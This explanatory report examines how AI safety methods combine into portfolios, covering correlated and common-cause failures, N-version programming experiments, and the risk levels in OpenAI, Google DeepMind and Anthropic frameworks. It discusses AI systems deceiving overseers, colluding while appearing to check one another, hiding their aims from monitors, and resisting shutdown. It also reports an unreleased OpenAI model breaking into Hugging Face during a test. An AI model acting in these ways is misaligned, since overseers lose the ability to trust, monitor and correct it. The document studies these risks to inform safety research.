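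The latest evidence fits the crosses for AI feedback. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model to follow a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules, for example by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The model learned the forbidden behaviour easily, though slightly more slowly than a model without the constitution training. This support is indirect, because they used a different training method from AI feedback and rewarded the misbehaviour itself.

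Scientist AI has gained a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. They define a dangerous predictor as one that would cause a chosen kind of harm with more than a set probability, even when a safety filter checks its answers. Under their assumptions,

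chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ share of dangerous predictors × enrichment by training

The share is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors at any level of error, before training favours some predictors over others. Enrichment is the factor by which training could raise that proportion. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and they expect little enrichment because training does not directly reward such coordination. These reasons are theoretical, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit behind the project, proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

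The argument addresses one reason for doubting Scientist AI at high capability, namely that the system might develop its own goals. It does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or larger systems that use the predictor to take actions. The guarantee also applies to only one predictor at a time, and interactions between several are left to future work. The marks for capability and collusion should therefore stay as they are in the text.

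The tick for generalisation looks less certain. Scientist AI does not rely on the usual safety training, but it must learn to tell "someone claimed this" from "this is true", and apply that distinction in fields where it has seen few confirmed facts. Bengio and colleagues treat its ability to do this as an assumption that needs testing. LawZero's statement that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety doesn't remove the cross for safety tax, because that cross depends on whether Scientist AI can match the abilities of conventional models.

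Generalisation is still a practical concern for current systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. The incident makes the condition in the last column look more likely, but it doesn't change any of the marks, because they don't account for likelihood.

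### Maps of assumptions and future designs

An older approach compares the assumptions behind research instead of rating whether methods will work. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, ordered research groups by how closely they expected future AI to resemble the systems of the time. Industry researchers tended to expect a closer resemblance, which favours experiments on existing systems, while those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, expected less, which favours theory. Krakovna also compared approaches by how abstract they were, whether they specified human values directly or learned them from data, and whether they assumed a single unified AI or one made of separate parts.

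The map was meant to help find gaps. Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, even if many people doubt that it will succeed. The neglected areas in 2017 included less popular learning algorithms and AI systems made of separate parts. The map's examples predate large language models, so it is a poor guide to where the gaps are now. Krakovna also described the placement of the groups as tentative and very approximate.

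Assumptions and failure modes are closely related, because a method may fail where an assumption it relies on is false. But a map of assumptions involves a weaker claim than a table of ticks. Readers can check what a research group assumes by asking its members or reading their papers, whereas nobody can yet check whether a method would control a superhuman AI. Such a map does not show which assumptions are more likely, so a funder who tried to cover them all equally could spend a lot on futures that will probably never happen.

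A table can easily suggest more knowledge than its makers have. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Generalizability Table*, for example, rates how well safety approaches would carry over to future AI architectures (the basic designs of AI systems). Language models wrote the wiki's pages, and any ratings without citations may be guesses. The wiki's automatic quality check found no footnotes or outside links on this page, so its ratings are not evidence about the approaches.

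One advantage of this layout over a grid of ticks is that it lists, beside each rating, what the approach requires and what threatens it. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, depends on access to the model and on a stable architecture. If developers switched to a very different design, readers would know which rating to question, whether or not they had reason to trust it before.

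## Can ratings of single methods be combined into a judgement of a portfolio?

A portfolio built for defence in depth fails only when all its methods fail at once. Ratings of single methods, whether in a method-scenario table or a scoring grid, don't show how often that happens.

### Ten methods that each fail one time in ten

Dung and Mai illustrate the point with ten safety methods, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. Any one working method is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

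0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing. A table that gave each method a 10% chance of failure would look the same in both cases.

Most real sets probably fall between these extremes, because some situations are hard for several methods. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses AI systems that write software alongside others that check it. A flaw gets through if the first system makes it and the second misses it. The chance of this is

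chance that both fail = (first failure rate × second failure rate) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent, positive if situations that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other.

Two safety methods might each fail in 55% of hard situations and 5% of easy ones, with one situation in ten being hard. Each method then fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures are independent within hard situations and within easy ones, both fail in about 30% of hard situations and 0.25% of easy ones. That is 3.25% of all situations, compared with 1% if the failures were fully independent. Ten such methods would all fail about once in 4,000 situations. This is much safer than one method, but about 2.5 million times worse than the one in ten billion expected from ten fully independent methods.

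### Why the best methods can make a poor set

Funders often rank projects and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) found that this practice fails to select the set of projects with the greatest combined benefit when their effects on risk are uncertain and correlated, as they often are. Cox also found that scoring systems in fields such as counter-terrorism and environmental protection ignore these correlations, so they generally give worse recommendations than they could.

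Suppose methods A and B each fail with probability 0.1, and always at the same time. Method C fails with probability 0.3, independently of the other two. A funder who can afford two methods and ranks them by reliability will pick A and B, and the chance that both fail is 0.1. With A and C, that chance would be 0.03 (0.1 × 0.3), so the better pair includes the least reliable method.

C's value depends on what else the funder has chosen, so giving it a higher score would not solve the problem in general. If the funder already had a method that always failed together with C, C would add nothing. One remedy is to rate the remaining methods again after each choice. Once A is in the set, B adds nothing and C cuts the chance of failure by 70%. But this approach can miss methods that are useful only in combination. An alarm that detects a stolen AI model and a team that can shut the model down may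 each be worthless alone, so a funder who considered them one at a time might fund neither.

Correlation can matter even when the benefits of two projects add up. Suppose each project has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The average total is 1,000 lives whether or not the projects succeed together. But the chance of saving nobody is 50% if both succeed or fail on the same assumption, and 25% if they are independent. A funder who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either pair, while one who especially wants to avoid total failure should choose the independent projects.

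### One tick in every column

A simple way to judge a set of methods from a method-scenario table is to count a condition as covered if at least one of the methods has a tick for it. By this rule, debate and representation engineering, the pair that Dung and Mai suggest studying, leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered.

The rule works when only one condition occurs at a time. When several occur together, the portfolio generally needs a single method with a tick for all of them. Suppose AI systems are both deceptive and willing to collude. Deception defeats representation engineering, because a model that learned to deceive early may trick it, and collusion defeats debate. A portfolio of these two methods then fails, even though each condition has a tick from one of them.

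Three other conditions also defeat debate and could combine with deception in the same way: extreme capability, emergent misalignment, and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. Dangerous generalisation defeats both methods by itself. If every cross meant certain failure, and debate's question mark for safety tax counted as a tick, the pair would fail in 94 of the 128 combinations of the seven conditions. These combinations aren't equally likely, so 94 out of 128 is not a probability, but it shows that a single uncovered column is a poor guide to how many combinations would defeat the pair.

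The count may be too pessimistic, because a tick can mean two different things. Representation engineering has a tick for collusion because collusion is irrelevant to how it works, but that doesn't help it protect debate from colluding debaters. It has a tick for emergent misalignment because it could probably guard a model against the problem. In that case it might also protect debate, and a working debate might then expose deception. But if deception had already disabled representation engineering, neither method could help the other. The outcome could depend on which problem arose first, which the table can't show.

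Deception and collusion also seem likely to occur together, because AI systems that secretly cooperate against their overseers while appearing to check one another are already deceiving people. If each condition has a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of both is 4% if they are independent, 10% if half of the deceptive systems also collude, and 20% if one never occurs without the other, but the table would be the same in all three cases.

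Representation engineering and Scientist AI look even better together, since at least one of them has a tick in every column. Representation engineering has crosses only for deception and dangerous generalisation, and Scientist AI has ticks for both. However, Scientist AI has a cross for safety tax. If that tax means nobody adopts it, only representation engineering remains, and the portfolio no longer covers deception or dangerous generalisation.

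The tick for representation engineering under safety tax does not help here, because adding a second method with a low safety tax doesn't make developers any more willing to accept the tax of Scientist AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody builds Scientist AI and, independently, a 30% chance of early deception. The pair would then have a 21% chance of losing its protection against deception, even though its row of combined ticks has no gap.

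### What a common cause does to extra layers

Safety engineers call the failure of several protections for the same reason a common-cause failure. A simple way to calculate its effect uses the beta factor, written β, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components. If each of N components fails with probability q, then

chance that all fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ᴺ

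The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that all the components fail separately. With ten methods, a failure probability of 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the first term is one in 100 and the second is less than one in ten billion. The total is therefore about one in 100, even though nine-tenths of each method's failures are independent.

| Number of methods | All failures independent (β = 0) | One failure in ten shared (β = 0.1) | All failures shared (β = 1) |
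|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, adding a third method reduces the risk a lot, but adding seven more after that reduces it by almost nothing. Halving β would cut the remaining risk roughly in half. A funder whose three methods share a weakness may therefore gain more from work on that weakness than from a fourth method that also has it.

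The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every method, when in practice it may affect only three out of ten. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns, but nobody has such records for the failure of safety methods in very capable AI. Even so, the formula shows that a calculation that assumes independence can be wrong by a factor of 100 million when just a tenth of failures are shared.

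### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task, and a computer uses the answer that most of the programs give. This should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test that assumption.

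Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

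The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One pair from different universities failed together 325 times, compared with about two times if their failures had been independent.

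Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Other shared mistakes rarely made programs fail on the same test. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed together on only eight tests. Similarly, two crosses in the same column of a safety table could represent failures that always happen together or rarely do.

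Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper cautioned that the result applied to one small program and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the 1986 specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of entry test, and 27 of these never failed in a million tests. There were 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

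Most of the affected programs made the same geometrical error. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same tests.

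Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The improvement came largely from outvoting unusual mistakes. One program had 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48, but no group failed more than 419 times. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to that maximum, because voting removed most of the individual errors but left the shared one almost unchanged.

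*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, which tested programs from 12 AI models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and that percentage fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking a model to solve the problem in an unconventional way had almost no effect on which tests its programs failed.

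The programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Safeguards against catastrophic risks may likewise fail together in the unusual situations where people most need a second one. If so, agreement between two methods on ordinary tests would give too optimistic a picture.

These experiments don't provide a value of β for AI safety, because the programs all did the same job from the same specification. That made them more likely to fail in the same way than a training method and a lock on a data centre would be. They are most comparable to human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, which all add a stage of training to the same kind of pretrained model. Given this evidence, anyone who assumes that such methods fail independently needs to justify that assumption.

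### What a rough table can still reveal

A funder without a table of shared weaknesses would often have to use a ranked list, which contains even less information about joint failure. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but shares its weaknesses with others. Their table lets funders follow that advice, at least roughly.

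If a funder rules out Scientist AI and iterated amplification as too expensive and ranks the other five methods by their number of crosses, representation engineering comes first, followed by human feedback, just ahead of debate. The top two methods leave deception and dangerous generalisation uncovered, because human feedback has a tick only where representation engineering already has one. Replacing human feedback with debate would also cover deception. This is the same mistake as choosing A and B over A and C, and a reader can find it by looking along two rows.

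A table of this kind is better for showing that a set of methods is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. A set is unsafe if a single condition defeats every method in it. To show that a set is safe, someone would have to check all the combinations of conditions, including ones that the table omits. Shared crosses can also overstate the danger, as the mistake with cosines shows, but such a false alarm usually just leads to a closer look.

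The table is therefore most useful as a list of questions. For debate and representation engineering, the questions are about dangerous generalisation and the four conditions that could combine with deception. Researchers could investigate these five cases without estimating anything for the other combinations.

### What a choice of portfolio needs

To turn a table into an estimate for a whole set, a funder needs the probability of each combination of conditions and the chance that every method fails in it:

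chance that the set fails = sum over all combinations of (chance of the combination × chance that all methods fail in it)

The next table applies this to debate and representation engineering, using invented figures and treating deception and collusion as the only conditions. Each method fails 60% of the time under the condition that threatens it and 5% of the time otherwise. Within each row, the two methods fail independently.

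| Conditions | Chance | Debate fails | Representation engineering fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Deception only | 10% | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Collusion only | 10% | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Both | 10% | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding the results gives a 4.4% chance that both methods fail. More than four-fifths of that comes from the bottom row. If deception and collusion were each still 20% likely but independent, they would occur together only 4% of the time, and the chance that both methods fail would be 2.6%. Each method fails 16% of the time in either case, so a funder could not tell which figure was right even from perfect ratings of the two methods.

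The probabilities of the conditions are the hardest part to obtain, and a later section covers ways of choosing without them. Researchers can measure some joint failures directly. Ghanem proposes measuring how often a checking system misses flaws made by the AI it checks, then dividing that rate by how often it misses flaws planted independently. If the checking system misses 30% of the AI's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, where 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem warns that buying the two systems from different companies doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because their models may have learned from much of the same public data. Ghanem reports no measurements, and the test can cover only flaws that researchers know how to plant.

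A funder also needs to know whether the methods can work in the same system. According to Dung and Mai, human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are largely compatible and easy to add to current models. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its safety in the same process, while current models gain most of their abilities first. Scientist AI needs new designs and training methods, and nobody knows yet whether developers can combine it with the current approach. If two methods can't be used together, the product of their failure rates doesn't apply to any system that developers could build.

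Incompatible methods can still belong in the same research portfolio. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some in reserve, so that developers can switch if, for example, AI systems begin to resist being shut down. A reserve helps only if people notice the problem and have time to switch. It offers less protection against deception, which may stay hidden, or against a sudden jump in capability.

Finally, judging a portfolio requires knowing what each measure costs. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated choices among safety measures that did not affect one another. Ranking them by simple formulas, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the same money could have bought. Ranking them by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98% to 100% at all but the smallest budgets. For example, a funder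 with $10 million could buy one project that cuts a risk by 5 percentage points, or five $2 million projects that cut it by 2 points each. A ranking that ignored cost would put the large project first, although the five small ones would together cut the risk by twice as much.

A ranked list can work well if its entries don't interact. A funder could group methods that share weaknesses or depend on one another into a single entry, and estimate what different versions of that group would achieve. The funder could then compare the group with unrelated projects by risk reduction per dollar.

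## What do the risk levels in frontier safety frameworks tell us?

AI developers usually tie safeguards to the levels in their frontier safety frameworks rather than choosing them from a costed list. The frameworks differ in what they grade and in how firmly a level commits the developer to act.

### Levels at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety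 Advisory Group also assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, overlaps with the older policy but uses three numbered tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI has similar tiers for cyberattacks and for loss of control over AI, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has none for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than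 testing beforehand.

Google DeepMind does grade manipulation, having added a Critical Capability Level for it in the September 2025 version of its framework. The same model could therefore have a manipulation rating at one company and none at the other. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level. Before releasing a model that has reached one, it reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

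Anthropic sets capability thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new weapons. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses words such as "low" to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company assigns these ratings itself, and has asked METR and its own model Claude to review parts of its assessment.

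Anthropic's risk ratings constrain the company less than they once did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A "low" rating at Anthropic is therefore largely a published argument that others can dispute, while a "Critical" rating at OpenAI comes closer to triggering action automatically.

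OpenAI has also started to rely less on levels. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges safeguards by the stages of a model's life, so they protect people even when the company has rated the model's risk too low. Researchers keep a model in an isolated environment, staff test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use, and further protections guard against misuse and misalignment after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that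 involve tools.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to define risk tiers by what a model can do. They may also include how the model tends to behave and estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has already reached.

The code allows the separate estimate of probability and severity to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples range from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a matrix with percentages on one axis and damage in euros on the other. A company can therefore comply without giving any numbers, in which case all the errors that earlier sections traced to coarse categories apply to its estimate.

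OpenAI's governance document shows how a company can meet these terms. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four risk areas, but the published levels describe only abilities. The document covers severity in a general definition of severe harm, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These thresholds are hard to compare with other scales. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 51 deaths would count only as "substantial", while a loss of $1 billion would count as "severe".

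### Ability is one part of risk

A capability threshold differs from a risk matrix in what it leaves out. For harm that people do with an AI model, a simple breakdown is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A capability level mainly helps estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but success also depends on safeguards and the target's defences. The number of attempts depends on who can use the model.

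Suppose two companies each have a model at the top risk level for cyberattacks. One company gives access to 200 vetted security firms, and attackers misuse the model twice a year. The other publishes its model for anyone to download, and attackers misuse it 2,000 times a year. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed and each success does the same harm, the second model causes a thousand times as much damage, even though both models are at the same level.

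OpenAI considers these differences when it judges residual risk, but it doesn't describe any levels for that judgement. It also relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The published grades therefore cover only the part of the assessment that is easiest to test, and people decide the rest using reasoning that outsiders mostly can't see.

Thresholds do have an advantage over the rows of a risk matrix because engineers can test for an ability. For example, they can test whether a model can break into a well-defended computer system, whereas no experiment can show directly that a catastrophe is "unlikely". Evaluators should also agree more often about a demonstrated ability than about a probability, although they could still disagree about vague terms in OpenAI's tiers, such as "meaningful" assistance and "many" hardened systems.

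Tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than at proving that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the test is much easier than the dangerous task, so that a model failing the test would almost certainly fail the task too. OpenAI adds safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

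### When the top level has no ceiling

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute said the result supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. The test favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the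 start. Even so, the result is good evidence that both should be rated Critical.

The Critical rating gives much less information about how far models exceed the threshold. It has no upper limit, like the "catastrophic" column of the example matrix, so GPT-6.2 Astra and a future model ten times as effective at attacking networks would share a rating. The success rate can't distinguish them either, because it is already 100%. The institute's cost figure still could. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, and a successor that did the same job for $10 would let an attacker make about 17 times as many attempts on the same budget.

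In the spring, the institute had found that its tests were becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year. Two models then beat the trend, and researchers said that the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of their tests. If a company can no longer measure differences above a threshold, it will find it hard to describe a higher threshold.

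The EU code's requirement for a tier that the model has not reached was a sensible precaution against this problem. OpenAI's description of Astra closely matches Tier 3, the highest tier for cyberattacks in its governance document. If Astra belongs there, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to have one that Astra has not reached.

A top level with no upper limit would do less harm if it always triggered the strongest safeguards available. But OpenAI requires safeguards to minimise the risk sufficiently, and what is sufficient depends on the model. Monitoring that works on Astra might fail on its successor, and the successor would not cross a new threshold that prompts a review. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would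 partly solve the problem, because each run would need its own safety argument, whatever the model's risk level. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework for them.

### What adds up to "very unlikely"?

Anthropic's August report is a rare example of a company showing how it builds a verbal rating. For misalignment, it covers three kinds of fault in a model and gives a verdict in words at each step. "Pervasive" misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in some.

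| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

The risk in the middle row depends heavily on how readers interpret the words. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that a model has the fault, and "somewhat likely" means an 80% chance that safeguards stop it, the chance that the model has the fault and safeguards fail is 0.2% (1% × 20%). If the words mean 5% and 60%, the chance is 2% (5% × 40%). Both readings are natural, and the second gives ten times the risk. Experiments described earlier found even wider differences in how people understand such words.

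Anthropic bases the "very unlikely" on four arguments, each with a weaker verdict. Experience with earlier models suggests that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", as do Anthropic's alignment tests. Experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misbehaviour suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does the specific training that the models received.

Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that a model has a particular fault, and any one of the arguments alone would lower that to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Four independent arguments would multiply the odds by 3/7 four times, leaving a chance of about 3%. But if all four depended on the same doubtful assumption, together they could be little stronger than one, leaving the chance near 30%.

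Anthropic's arguments share the assumption that a model can't hide its aims from the people and systems that check it. If it can, the evidence from earlier models and from alignment tests counts for much less. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to be very good at hiding their aims. Setting out the arguments is useful because critics can find the shared assumption, which a rating of "low" alone would have hidden. But it doesn't show how much the four arguments overlap, and the final rating depends heavily on that.

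The August report also raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons changed too, after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. The earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether either change means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

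### Two reasons for one "low"

METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

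*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists three kinds of argument that a developer can use in a safety case. An inability argument holds that the model couldn't do the harm, a control argument that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument that it is unlikely to try. The word "low" can rest on any of them. For a model that might act against its developers,

chance of catastrophe = chance that it tries × chance that it is able × chance that safeguards fail

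The figures below are invented.

| | Tries | Able | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, limited ability | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Model B, well aligned | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| A's successor | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| B's successor | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Both original models deserve the same rating. When ability rises to 50%, A's successor poses 50 times as much risk as A, while B's successor poses no more risk than B. Someone who knew only that a company's last model was rated "low" could not tell which outcome to expect from the next one. On METR's reading, Anthropic's models were closer to A.

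A rating that rests on models' inability to do serious damage also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's report covered models up to July 15, and METR published its review three months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests showed abilities that could speed up AI research growing fast and getting harder to measure. If misaligned models need similar abilities to do serious damage, the main support for the "low" rating is weakening and becoming harder to check.

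METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's agreement is therefore modest evidence that the rating was right, and Anthropic at least did not use its veto to suppress METR's criticism.

A similar split had appeared in the spring, when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the rating on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged later, including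 METR's own tests of the model.

In both cases, the company and the reviewer chose the same label, so a statistic such as kappa would show perfect agreement. But they disagreed about whether the company had shown that the label was correct. This disagreement is more informative than the matching labels because ratings of future models depend on the method used to produce them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' statements about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators publish concrete evidence than certify verdicts, so that other scientists can form their own view. Such evidence would have helped readers of the October review more than a second opinion on whether the risk was "low".

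### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A policy that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting each other's practices.

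The graders all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes AI risk management. They scored the policies against a framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier in 2025, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos was also one of the graders. The framework gives the criteria a consistent basis, but a company that manages risk by a different theory will score badly. The paper acknowledges that scoring involved subjective judgement. It gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. A second team with a different background would have to score the same policies to show how much the totals depend on the graders.

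Changing the weights could also change the order of the companies. The best scores in the four groups were 75% for governance, 54% for treatment, 47% for identification and 39% for analysis. Their plain average is 54%, the same as the overall ceiling, so the four groups appear to count equally. If one company scored 30% for governance and 14% in each other group, and a second scored 10% for governance and 20% in each other group, equal weights would put the first ahead by 18% to 17.5%. If governance counted for only a tenth of the total, the second would lead by 19% to 15.6%. Anthropic would stay ahead of Cohere, which it leads by 26 points, under most such changes, but companies near the median might change places. Scores on single criteria can also differ greatly from the totals. For example, Cohere was one of only four companies to get any credit for having an executive in charge of risk.

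The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' safety research and information sharing as well as their written policies. The institute picks a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists, who give each company a letter grade in each of six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies grades around D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from very advanced AI.

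Averaging letter grades raises the same difficulty as averaging any ordinal scale. The two assessments also give quite different impressions of the same company because they use different standards. Anthropic comes first in both, but 34% sounds like a failure and a C+ sounds like a passable result. The agreement on first place is weaker evidence than it seems, since both groups of graders relied heavily on what companies had published about themselves.

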